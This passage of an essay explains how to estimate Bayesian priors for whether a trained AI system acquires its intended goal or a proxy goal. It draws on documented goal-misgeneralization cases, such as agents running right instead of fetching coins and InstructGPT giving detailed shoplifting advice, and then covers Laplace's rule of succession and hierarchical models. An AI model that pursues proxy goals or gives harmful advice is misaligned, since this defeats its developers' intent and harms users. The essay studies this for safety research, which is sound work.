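# Estimating a prior for a trained AI system's goal from a few dissimilar documented cases

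## The question, the documented cases and three kinds of uncertainty

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers write the reward with a goal in mind, but training covers a limited range of situations, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour within that range. A system that earns full reward may therefore have acquired either the intended goal or a *proxy goal*, which earns high reward because it matches the intended goal in training but differs from it in other situations. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

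A prior for a trained AI system's goal is the probability that someone assigns to each candidate goal before examining the system. Anyone who decides how closely to inspect a new system, or how far to trust a clean test result, relies on such a prior, whether or not they write it down. The early evidence consists of nine published cases that differ in task, architecture and training. Researchers picked or built most of them because the system went wrong. The problem is how to estimate a prior for the next system from these cases, and how much confidence that estimate deserves.

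### Goals that fit the training equally well

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave nothing. "Fetch the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same moves and the same reward in all of these levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

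Saying that a system has a "goal" here implies little about its inner nature. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to a system when its behaviour in some setting can be viewed as performing a task well, and requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire for it. Langosco's group instead compares two explanations of a path through the game, that an agent is pursuing some reward or that a "device" is following a fixed rule from observations to actions. If the agent explanation fits better and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah's group also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting.

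A trained system may also pursue neither the intended goal nor the proxy. When Shah's group turned one navigating agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and pursued no recognisable goal.

In Bayesian statistics, the *prior* is the probability of each candidate goal before considering the evidence. The *likelihood* of a goal is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system had that goal. Multiplying the two for each goal and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after considering the evidence.

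CoinRun shows why the prior matters so much. The intended goal and the proxy goal predict the training behaviour equally well, so their likelihoods are equal, and a million more training levels of the same kind would not change the odds between them. Only a situation in which the two goals predict different behaviour can shift those odds, and the result still depends on the prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems with the intended goal pass some test 95% of the time and systems with the proxy goal pass it 30% of the time. If a new system passes, someone who began with a 10% probability of a proxy goal should now hold about 3%. Someone who began at 50% should move to 24%, and someone who began at 90% should move to 74% and so still expect the proxy goal.

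Langosco and colleagues wrote down this calculation for reward functions in general and carried it out on a 20 × 20 board, where the candidate goals were squares and each got the same prior probability. The method worked well there, separating paths that head competently for the wrong square from paths that merely break down. For richer environments, they concede that "it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives" and that the computation soon becomes intractable. The framework of Shah and colleagues has the same gap, since by their own account it establishes that training can yield either goal but not which one it will yield.

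One source for the missing prior is the record of earlier systems. *Approximating multivariate posterior distribution functions from Monte Carlo samples* describes how the posterior from one data set can serve as the prior for the next in Bayesian inference. Medical statisticians already work this way. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* explains how to turn earlier trials, including the variation between them, into a prior for the treatment effect in a new trial with children. Similarly, the goals that resulted from old AI training setups can be used to estimate a posterior for how often proxies arise, which in turn gives a prior for the goal of a system that nobody has yet examined.

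That chain needs a judgement called *exchangeability*, that the order and labels of the cases carry no information. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) explain it for medical studies in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. The effects in different studies may well differ, but nobody can tell in advance which will be larger. People often mistake this for a stronger claim. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when the records showed that they differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that he had taken "exchangeable" to mean "identical".

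Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an unlimited series of yes-or-no outcomes to be exchangeable must treat them as if they were independent draws at the same unknown rate θ. Here θ is the *proxy rate*, the share of training runs in a given setup, or of setups in a population, that end in a proxy goal.

The judgement of exchangeability fails when someone knows a feature that is relevant to the outcome. Higgins and colleagues then allow exchangeability only for the variation that remains after the analysis accounts for that feature. Such features are easy to name for goal outcomes, and the experiments below contain several.

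### The record of 2021 and 2022

The table lists the nine early cases. The first four come from Langosco and colleagues, who adapted their games from Procgen, a suite of games that generates new levels automatically. The other five come from Shah and colleagues at DeepMind.

| Case | Intended goal | Proxy goal | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Run to the right-hand end of the level | How often the agent missed a randomly placed coin and went to the end |
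| Maze I | Reach the cheese | Go to the upper right corner | Performance with the cheese at random spots, as its training region grew from size 1 to size 16 |
| Maze II | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | Choices between a yellow gem and a red line: the gem 89% of the time (n = 102) |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Gather keys | Average reward in mazes with twice as many keys as chests |
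| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Average shields and apples collected, for 8 agents with 100 test episodes each |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Reward per step and trees left, over 256 copies of the environment |
| Linear expressions | Compute the value with the fewest questions | Ask at least one question, then compute | Probability of a question or an answer, over 100 prompts per number of unknowns |
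| Cultural transmission | Visit the rewarding places in order | Follow the partner | Score with each type of partner, over 100 random seeds |
| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful | One answer to one question about shoplifting |

The last column is the awkward one for anybody who wants a prior. None of the nine cases comes with the figure that would help most, the number of training runs that ended in the proxy goal out of all the runs. The 89% in Maze II is a share of choices at test time, leaving out occasions when the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It describes how consistently a trained agent behaves. It does not give the chance that training produces such an agent. On that point Langosco's group reports that the behaviour was consistent across "multiple random seeds" without giving their number. (A random seed fixes the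 chance elements of a run, such as the network's starting weights.)

The cases also differ in how well a single proxy describes the whole system. In CoinRun, the researchers tested whether the agent was seeking the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But a second component, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The two components had therefore learned different proxies, and "run to the right" describes only the one that chooses the moves.

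In Keys and Chests, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. When the proportions were reversed, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

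Monster Gridworld has no sharp line between the proxy and the intended goal. Shields protect the agent from monsters but earn no reward. Shah's group trained agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present and shields are worth having, and then ran them for 200 steps. Late in the longer episodes, when most monsters had been destroyed, the agents still collected too many shields and too few apples. They did shift partway towards apples, and the researchers place them in the middle of a spectrum between the two goals. Counting this case as one full proxy outcome therefore overstates how far the agents pursued the proxy.

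In Tree Gridworld, the goal observed depends on when the agent is examined. The agent learns continuously in a world that never resets, where trees regrow slowly once few remain. As it gets better at chopping, it clears the trees from most copies of the world, gets almost no reward for a long time, and then learns to chop sustainably. It therefore shows a proxy goal at the early peak and the intended goal later. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and never recovered.

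The linear expressions case involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for each unknown and then answers. The model behaved correctly with one or three unknowns, but with none it asked redundant questions, such as what the value of 6 was. Whether ten examples in a prompt are comparable to a training run depends on the definition, and the one in Shah and colleagues is broad enough to cover both.

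The cultural transmission case seems to have arisen more by accident in ordinary research, and Shah's group describes it as found in the wild. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When the agent was paired at test time with a partner that deliberately went to the wrong spheres, it followed that partner and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe the negative rewards as it received them.

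InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences, is weaker evidence, so the record is better described as eight cases and a doubtful ninth. The researchers label it a "possible example". Asked about stealing from a grocery shop, the model gave detailed advice. But the people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred that kind of answer. If so, the model learned what the feedback rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy.

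Maze II raises a different difficulty. The agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered it a yellow gem or a red line. It preferred the gem, which, as Langosco's group acknowledges, is a failure only if the designers meant "line". If they had meant "yellow thing", the same agent would be a success. The goal outcome therefore depends on both the system and the designers' intention, which somebody has to state beforehand.

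### How many cases there are

The headline result in all nine cases is a proxy goal, if one accepts InstructGPT as an example. Small changes to the training reverse several of these results. In CoinRun, goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah's group replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and found that agents whose training coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere. Monster Gridworld agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. In Maze I, correct generalization became more likely as the researchers widened the corner region where the cheese could lie, though the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

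Adding two of these repaired setups to the list, CoinRun with coins across the last fifth of the level and Monster Gridworld with 100-step episodes, changes the failure rate from nine out of nine to nine out of eleven. Langosco's group also trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with a different frequency of random coin placement and its own outcome. One could count the series as a single case or count each agent separately, which could make the series outnumber all the other cases. The failure rate therefore depends on how one divides the record into cases, even before one chooses a statistical method. The two CoinRun setups also aren't exchangeable in practice, because anyone who knew which agent had seen random coins would have different expectations for the two.

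Counting each training run as a separate case makes the number larger still. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of Maze II, which took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor compared with 40 hours for the original. In one batch of 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

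Their explanation is that screens encode yellow as red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relied on the green channel would then be drawn to a green line, and one that relied on the red channel would go for the gem. If so, an apparent preference for shape was a preference for one colour channel, settled largely by chance. In a further batch of 512 agents, exactly one combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. These results count as a thousand cases for predicting what a retrained agent would do in this maze, but as much closer to one case for predicting what a system with a different task and architecture would do.

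Systematic studies have since become more common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how rarely a proxy and the intended goal must call for different behaviour during training for the proxy to survive. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared over 100 training sequences and found that shape tended to guide their agents more than colour did, the reverse of the result in Maze II.

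### Six invented environments

The real cases lack counts of runs, so an invented data set is useful for arithmetic. Suppose researchers build six environments and train ten systems in each, changing only the random seed. They then test every system in situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different behavior.

| Environment (invented) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
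|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a proxy goal, out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Of the 60 runs, 36 (60%) end in a proxy goal, but hardly any of the environments have an observed rate close to 60%. If every environment had a true proxy rate of 60%, the chance of seeing no proxy goals in ten runs, as in D, would be 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. The environments must therefore differ in their underlying rates.

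### Three quantities behind one percentage

A statement like "the chance of a proxy goal is 60%" can mean three different things, and each has a different value in the invented data.

The *predictive probability* is the single probability that the next system has a proxy goal, averaged over the uncertainty about θ. For one run in a seventh environment with no particular resemblance to the six, a crude estimate is the overall rate of 60%. For an eleventh run in environment D, the estimate would be far lower.

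Another kind of uncertainty concerns the average rate across environments. It depends on the amount of evidence, and the standard error measures it. Treating all 60 runs as interchangeable gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is too small because runs in the same environment resemble one another. Treating the six environments as the units gives about 18 points.

The last quantity is the spread of the true rates across setups, which statisticians write as τ. In the invented data, the observed shares have a standard deviation of about 43 percentage points, and allowing for chance variation in the ten runs per environment lowers this only to about 42. For rates, statisticians often measure τ on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of θ/(1 − θ), which keeps a model from predicting rates below 0 or above 1.

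With 600 environments of the same mixed kind, the standard error of the average would fall to about 2 points. The spread would stay at over 40, and most of the doubt about the rate in any one new environment would remain. Higgins and colleagues show how easily a summary can hide the spread. They compared eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients with 80 artificial studies. The effects showed no detectable variation across the real trials but varied wildly across the artificial studies, which were constructed to give the same estimated average and standard error. A reader who saw only those two figures could not have told which set had the varying effects.

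How much does the width matter, if the predictive probability is the same? For a single decision about a single system, where only that system's goal is at stake, it makes no difference. For several systems it can matter enormously. Suppose that a developer trains ten systems in one setup whose proxy rate θ is completely unknown, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Each system then has a predictive probability of one half. For a given θ, all ten have the intended goal with probability (1 − θ)¹⁰, and averaging over θ gives

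$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^{10}\,d\theta = \frac{1}{11}.$$

If ten systems share an unknown rate of proxy goals, with all rates equally likely, then every number of proxies from zero to ten is equally likely, and the probability that all ten systems have the intended goal is about 9%. If each system's goal is instead decided by an independent fair coin flip, that probability is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. The expected number of proxies is five in both cases, but complete success and complete failure are each about 93 times as probable under the shared unknown rate. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who can tolerate five bad systems but not ten.

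The same uniform distribution gives a different answer if it describes the spread of rates between setups. Suppose researchers *knew* that rates across a population of setups were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the developer drew ten setups from it independently and trained one system in each. Learning that one setup had a low rate would then give no information about the others, and the chance that all ten systems have the intended goal would drop back to 1/1,024. The ten outcomes would be independent because they would no longer depend on a single uncertain rate shared by all the systems.

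The distinction also determines what we can learn from a past case. If the ten systems share an unknown θ, finding a proxy goal in the first raises the probability of one in each of the other nine. If the population of rates is known and the setups have nothing further in common, finding a proxy goal in one system does not change the probability for the next. Documented cases can therefore inform a prior for a system from a new setup only to the extent that something about the population is still unknown or the new setup shares some relevant feature with the old ones.

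## Counting cases with the rule of succession

The simplest way to turn the documented cases into a prior is to count how many ended in a proxy goal. The plain fraction will not do, because nine out of nine would make a proxy goal certain in the tenth system. No later evidence can move a probability of 1, so anyone who adopted it would have to disregard every test that the new system passed. The *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, repairs the fraction by adding one to the number of proxy outcomes and two to the number of cases. After s proxy outcomes in n cases, the probability that the next case ends in a proxy goal is

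$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule of succession has the advantage of resting on two clear assumptions. The first is that the cases are exchangeable, and the second is that every value of θ, the proxy rate in a population of setups, is equally probable before any data. A reader who disagrees with the estimate can see which one to dispute. The estimate is never 0 or 1, and it approaches the observed share as cases accumulate. The method also doesn't require estimating how much setups differ from one another, which would be hard to do from nine cases.

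Engineers use the same formula for safety-critical systems. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. They estimate a component's failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2) and call this a common approach in safety applications. In their worked example, engineers re-enact a rare traffic scene 1,000 times on a test track, and three sensors miss the intruding vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. Dividing failures by trials would give the first sensor a failure probability of zero, while the formula gives 1/1,002.

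### Deriving the rule

The derivation starts from a uniform prior, so the density of θ is 1 between 0 and 1. If the true rate is θ, a particular sequence of s proxy outcomes and n − s other outcomes has probability θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The number of sequences with these counts does not depend on θ, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem, and the posterior density of θ is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

For any given θ, the next case ends in a proxy goal with probability θ. Averaging θ over the posterior gives

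$$P(\text{next is a proxy}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{s+1}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\theta}.$$

Both integrals have a standard solution: the integral of θʲ(1 − θ)ᵏ from 0 to 1 is j! k!/(j + k + 1)!. Substituting it, we get

$$\frac{(s+1)!\,(n-s)!}{(n+2)!}\times\frac{(n+1)!}{s!\,(n-s)!}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The uniform prior is one member of the *beta* family, whose densities are proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ with a and b above zero. The same steps then lead to

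$$P(\text{next is a proxy}) = \frac{s+a}{n+a+b}.$$

The data enter this formula only by adding s to a and n − s to b. So a and b act as counts of imaginary earlier cases, with a cases that ended in a proxy goal and b cases that did not. Laplace's rule has one of each. The ratio a/(a + b) is the prior probability of a proxy goal, and the sum a + b determines how many real cases it takes to outweigh that prior. Laplace's two imaginary cases hardly matter in a test with 1,000 trials, but with only nine real cases they make up 18% of the total.

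### Why an unknown rate at all

De Finetti's theorem justifies speaking of an unknown rate even though nobody draws training setups at random from a population, because it assumes only exchangeability. Anyone who judges an endless series of cases exchangeable must also expect the share of proxies to settle towards some limit. That limit is θ, and the prior is the person's opinion about where it lies. The theorem doesn't determine the prior, so Laplace's uniform prior is a further choice.

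The theorem in this form applies only to an infinite sequence, but the rule also holds for a finite one. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows this with N + 1 urns of N balls each, containing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N black balls. Any exchangeable opinion about a population of N cases is equivalent to picking one urn, with some probability for each, and drawing out its balls at random one by one. If all the urns are equally probable, the chance that the next ball is black is again (s + 1)/(n + 2), for any N. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier found this result in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad published it in 1918. A forecaster who expects developers to try only a few hundred more setups can therefore use the same formula as one who expects millions.

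### Nine proxy outcomes in nine cases

For the nine cases, s and n are both 9 and Laplace's rule gives 10/11, or 0.91. Leaving out InstructGPT, the doubtful ninth case, changes this only to 9/10.

The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the physicist Harold Jeffreys, uses half an imaginary case on each side. It puts more of its weight near 0 and 1, which suits someone who thinks that most things either nearly always happen or hardly ever do. For nine agreeing cases, it gives 9.5/10, or 0.95. The *Haldane prior*, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, uses no imaginary cases and gives 9/9, or 1. The rule avoids certainty only when a and b are both positive. The Haldane prior isn't strictly a probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite, and the total is still infinite after the nine cases are counted.

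Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ lies below x is x¹⁰. Setting this equal to 2.5% and 97.5% gives a central 95% interval from about 0.69 to 0.997. Under this model, the nine cases make it very probable that more than two thirds of setups end in a proxy goal. That is a surprisingly strong conclusion from nine cases, and it depends on treating them as independent draws from the same population as the next system.

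### Dividing the outcomes differently

Laplace's rule gives every possible outcome the same prior probability, so the prior for a proxy goal depends on how many outcomes are counted. If the only outcomes are the intended goal and a proxy, the prior for a proxy is one half. A trained system may also pursue some other goal, or no recognisable goal, like the navigating agent with the inverted view. Counting these cases as a third outcome lowers the prior for a proxy to one third.

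Huttegger (2016) gives the general rule for several kinds of outcome. If kind i has occurred nᵢ times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is

$$\frac{n_i+\alpha_i}{n+\sum_j \alpha_j},$$

where each α is the number of imaginary cases for that kind. One imaginary case for each of the three kinds gives (9 + 1)/(9 + 3) = 10/12, or 0.83. No new evidence has come in, yet the probability has fallen by 8 percentage points.

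Dividing the outcomes differently can just as easily raise the estimate. Suppose an analyst separates proxies into four kinds, perhaps those based on location, colour, collecting objects and copying a partner, and keeps the intended goal as the fifth outcome. With one imaginary case for each outcome, the prior probability of any kind of proxy rises to 4/5, and the nine cases raise it to 13/14, or 0.93.

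Philosophers have long attacked the idea behind this, the *principle of indifference*, which treats alternatives as equally probable if nobody knows a reason to favour one. The logician William Stanley Jevons applied it to the statement that "a platythliptic coefficient is positive", where the adjective meant nothing to anyone. As Zabell recounts, John Maynard Keynes asked in reply whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half for people who know no Arabic. People who understand the description of an outcome already know something about it.

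The philosopher Rudolf Carnap responded by treating the choice of rule as a dial. In his *continuum of inductive methods*, the probability of an outcome that has occurred nᵢ times is

$$\frac{n_i+\lambda/k}{n+\lambda},$$

where k is the number of kinds and λ is the total number of imaginary cases. At λ = 0 this is the plain fraction, at λ = k it is Laplace's rule for k kinds, and as λ grows without limit the evidence stops counting. Holding λ at 2 while moving from two kinds to three lowers the answer for the nine cases from 0.91 to 0.88. The dependence on the division is weaker but still there.

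This dependence on how finely the alternatives are split disappears only if they can receive unequal numbers of imaginary cases, as in Huttegger's formula, which he notes is equivalent to Carnap's mature system. An analyst can assign one imaginary case to proxy goals as a whole and divide another between "intended" and "other". The answer is then 10/11 however finely the analyst splits the non-proxy goals. But the analyst still has to choose to give proxies one imaginary case out of two, and no logical principle determines that choice. Zabell concludes that alternatives are equally probable "when we judge them to be so".

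Nobody has a complete list of goals to divide up, either. Before the Keys and Chests experiment, few people would have listed "collect the pictures of keys in the inventory display". Zabell (1991) explains in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that when the possible outcomes are not all known in advance, exchangeability has to apply to how observations group into kinds rather than to a sequence of labelled outcomes. For a forecaster who only needs the total probability of a proxy, fixing the broad categories is enough.

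### Setups that always or never produce a proxy

A uniform prior gives zero probability to the single value θ = 1. Someone who uses Laplace's rule must therefore be certain that, in an unlimited series of setups, some will not end in a proxy goal. This lowers the predicted chance of a long run of proxy goals. After n proxy outcomes in n cases, the chance that the next z are all proxies too is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1), so after nine out of nine, the chance that the next ten are all proxies is only one half. Jeffreys complained that confidence this low "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

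*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs a remedy that Haldane published in 1932, which is separate from the prior named after him. It puts half of the prior probability on θ = 1 exactly, the hypothesis of a universal law, and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. Each proxy outcome then raises the probability of the universal law, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n proxy outcomes with no exceptions. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the probability that the next case ends in a proxy is 1 − 1/(n + 2)². A more symmetric version puts a quarter of the prior probability on θ = 0 and a quarter on θ = 1.

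| Prior for θ | Next system has a proxy goal, after 9 of 9 | Next ten all have proxy goals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| A quarter on θ = 0, a quarter on θ = 1, the rest uniform | 0.985 | 0.92 |
| Half on θ = 1, the rest uniform | 0.992 | 0.95 |

These priors differ by at most 8 percentage points for a single system, but for ten systems the probability nearly doubles between the top row and the bottom one. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more elaborate mixture on the grounds that simple processes often give the same outcome every time. After 12 successes in 12 trials, its prior gives about a 98% probability of another success, compared with 93% under Laplace's rule. A commenter objected that enough data will outweigh any reasonable prior. The author agreed about large samples but replied that the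 choice of prior matters when there are fewer than about 15 observations, as there are with the nine cases here.

For a population of setups, the extra weight on θ = 1 has no effect, because the repaired versions of CoinRun and Monster Gridworld count as intended outcomes, and a single intended outcome rules out the hypothesis that every setup ends in a proxy. The hypothesis that none does is ruled out by any of the proxy cases. This leaves only the uniform part of the prior. Adding the two repaired setups to the nine proxy cases then gives a probability of (9 + 1)/(11 + 2), or 0.77, that the next setup ends in a proxy.

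Extreme values of θ are more plausible when θ is the share of runs in one fixed setup. Retraining the original CoinRun agent could well give the same proxy every time. But this isn't safe to assume, since retraining in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze gave agents with different preferences.

### What forecasters changed

The best-known recent use of the rule in AI concerns the different question of when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He begins by counting each year since 1956, when AI research became a field, as a failed trial. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/66 that developers will build AGI in the next year and 20% that they will do so by 2036.

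Davidson then rejects this result, because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. His replacement has four inputs. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first attempt, and the number of imaginary successes controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The other two inputs are a start date and a definition of a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v imaginary successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

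$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

Davidson prefers first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 per calendar year. A value of 1/300 with one imaginary success gives 4% by 2036. Progress may track research effort and computing power better than the calendar, so he also tries models that define trials by those quantities. His central estimate after weighting the models is about 8%. Other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%, with the first-trial probability making the most difference.

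That input carries over directly to goal outcomes as the prior probability of a proxy goal, a/(a + b), which need not be one half. The number of imaginary successes needs more care. Every trial in Davidson's data failed, so only the imaginary successes keep his estimate above zero. The nine cases here all ended in proxy goals, so the imaginary *intended* outcomes keep the estimate below one.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of a proxy goal. If they express this as one imaginary proxy and nine imaginary intended outcomes, the nine real cases raise the probability to 10/19, or 53%. If they keep the same proportion but use only two imaginary cases in total (0.2 proxy and 1.8 intended), it rises to 9.2/11, or 84%. A complete description of the prior therefore includes the total number of imaginary cases, which can matter as much as the starting probability.

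Davidson needs a start date because a year without AGI counts as a failure only if people were seriously trying to build it. Goal outcomes don't need one, because a training setup gives its outcome when someone tests the system, however many years that took. Davidson also assigns a weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, or 20% in his low-end estimate. The equivalent for goal outcomes would be prior weight on exactly θ = 0, which the first documented proxy removes.

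Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, correct a fault that arises when trials are stretches of time. They imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want the chance of another quiet decade. One counts a single ten-year trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 0.52. The seismologists disagree because a uniform prior per decade and a uniform prior per year are different opinions about earthquakes. With S events in a fixed period of T years, Sevilla and Erdil recommend

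$$P(\text{no event in the next } t \text{ years})=\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)},$$

which gives one half for the quiet decade however finely anyone divides the time.

This formula concerns waiting times and doesn't apply to goals, but the problem of defining a trial carries over. Suppose each of the nine setups had 100 runs and every run ended in a proxy goal. Counting setups would still give 10/11, while counting runs would give 901/902. Dividing a decade without an event into months adds no information, so a suitable prior can cancel the effect of having more trials. Extra runs add information, but mostly about the setup that produced them. No choice of a and b can express that, because the rule of succession uses a single rate for all cases.

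### Unlike cases as repeats of one experiment

The underlying objection, which the logician George Boole made in 1854, is that the rule applies only if observing events resembles drawing balls from an urn. The BMW engineers try to secure that resemblance in their example by re-enacting one traffic scene under conditions drawn at random from a distribution based on road data. Where designers can identify a shared cause of failures, Werling and colleagues advise splitting the data by cause and applying the formula to each part. Nobody drew the nine goal cases from a common distribution, so Boole's objection applies to them.

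The six invented environments illustrate the drawback. Ten runs in environment D produced no proxy goals, while all 60 runs together produced 36. If all the runs are treated as repeats of one experiment, the probability of a proxy goal in the eleventh run of D is 37/62, or 60%. If only the runs in D count, it is 1/12, or 8%. The rule has no way to give the other five environments partial weight, so using it means either ignoring what makes D different or discarding the other 50 runs.

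Defenders of the rule reply that it is a starting point for someone who knows only the tally. Laplace took this view. Given about five thousand years of sunrises, he put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one, but he added that the number is incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Sevilla and Erdil likewise recommend their version as a rule of thumb, not a substitute for careful analysis. Davidson's later essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* accepts the plain rule where the track record is the main evidence, as it may be for how long Christianity will last.

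The reply is fair, but a developer rarely knows so little. They know what the reward was, and often whether training ever separated the intended goal from its likely proxies. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan called the rule's probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge could only raise. That is true of sunrises, but with goals, other knowledge can also lower the probability. A developer who has scattered the coins across the training levels, for example, has good reason to start well below 0.91.

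## Pooling dissimilar cases with a hierarchical model

Unlike the rule of succession, a *hierarchical model* can give the other environments partial weight, and it estimates that weight from the data.

People who favour such models argue that the environments differ but are related, so we should neither merge them nor analyse each one alone. Somebody who learned that five new environments had all produced proxy goals would be more confident of finding one in a sixth, and a separate analysis of each environment can't reflect that. Medical statisticians face the same situation when they test one treatment on several subtypes of a disease. R-universe's *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses*, a statistical software guide, describes a method that Thall and colleagues published in 2003 and applied to sarcoma, a type of cancer. They assume that the effects in the subtypes are different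 but exchangeable and correlated, so good results in one subtype raise expectations for the others.

### Two levels of chance

The model has two levels. At the lower level, environment j has its own proxy rate θⱼ, and each of its nⱼ runs ends in a proxy goal with that probability. The number of proxy outcomes yⱼ is then binomial:

$$y_j \mid \theta_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\theta_j).$$

At the upper level, the rates come from a population distribution with unknown mean and spread. The model no longer has to assume that runs from different environments are exchangeable, only that the environments are.

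One common choice for the population is a beta distribution, written in terms of its mean φ and a *concentration* κ:

$$\theta_j \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa\varphi,\ \kappa(1-\varphi)\big),\qquad \text{Var}(\theta_j)=\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{\kappa+1}.$$

In this *beta-binomial* model, a large κ means that the environments have nearly the same rate. With φ = 0.5 and κ = 2, every rate is equally probable. If κφ and κ(1 − φ) are both below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most environments near a rate of 0 or 1.

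The other common choice is a normal distribution for the log-odds of each rate:

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}\sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\tau^2).$$

Here τ is the spread between cases. This version is easier to extend, because an analyst can add terms to the log-odds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, does this on a large scale, with separate random terms for the benchmark, the task, the model, the scaffold (the software that lets the model act) and several of their combinations. The analyst could also add known features of a training setup as explanatory variables in the same way.

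### How far to pull each estimate

A tutorial for Stan, a program that fits Bayesian models, describes three ways to treat the groups. *Complete pooling* assumes all groups have the same rate, so the population variance is zero. *No pooling* treats the rates as unrelated, equivalent to an infinite population variance (on the log-odds scale, an infinite τ). *Partial pooling* lies between the two and estimates the variance from the data.

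For the beta version, the size of the adjustment follows from the formula for imaginary cases. If φ and κ are known, the population acts as κφ imaginary proxy outcomes and κ(1 − φ) imaginary outcomes of other kinds. The estimate for environment j is therefore

$$\frac{y_j+\kappa\varphi}{n_j+\kappa}
=\underbrace{\frac{n_j}{n_j+\kappa}}_{\text{own record}}\cdot\frac{y_j}{n_j}
+\underbrace{\frac{\kappa}{n_j+\kappa}}_{\text{population}}\cdot\varphi .$$

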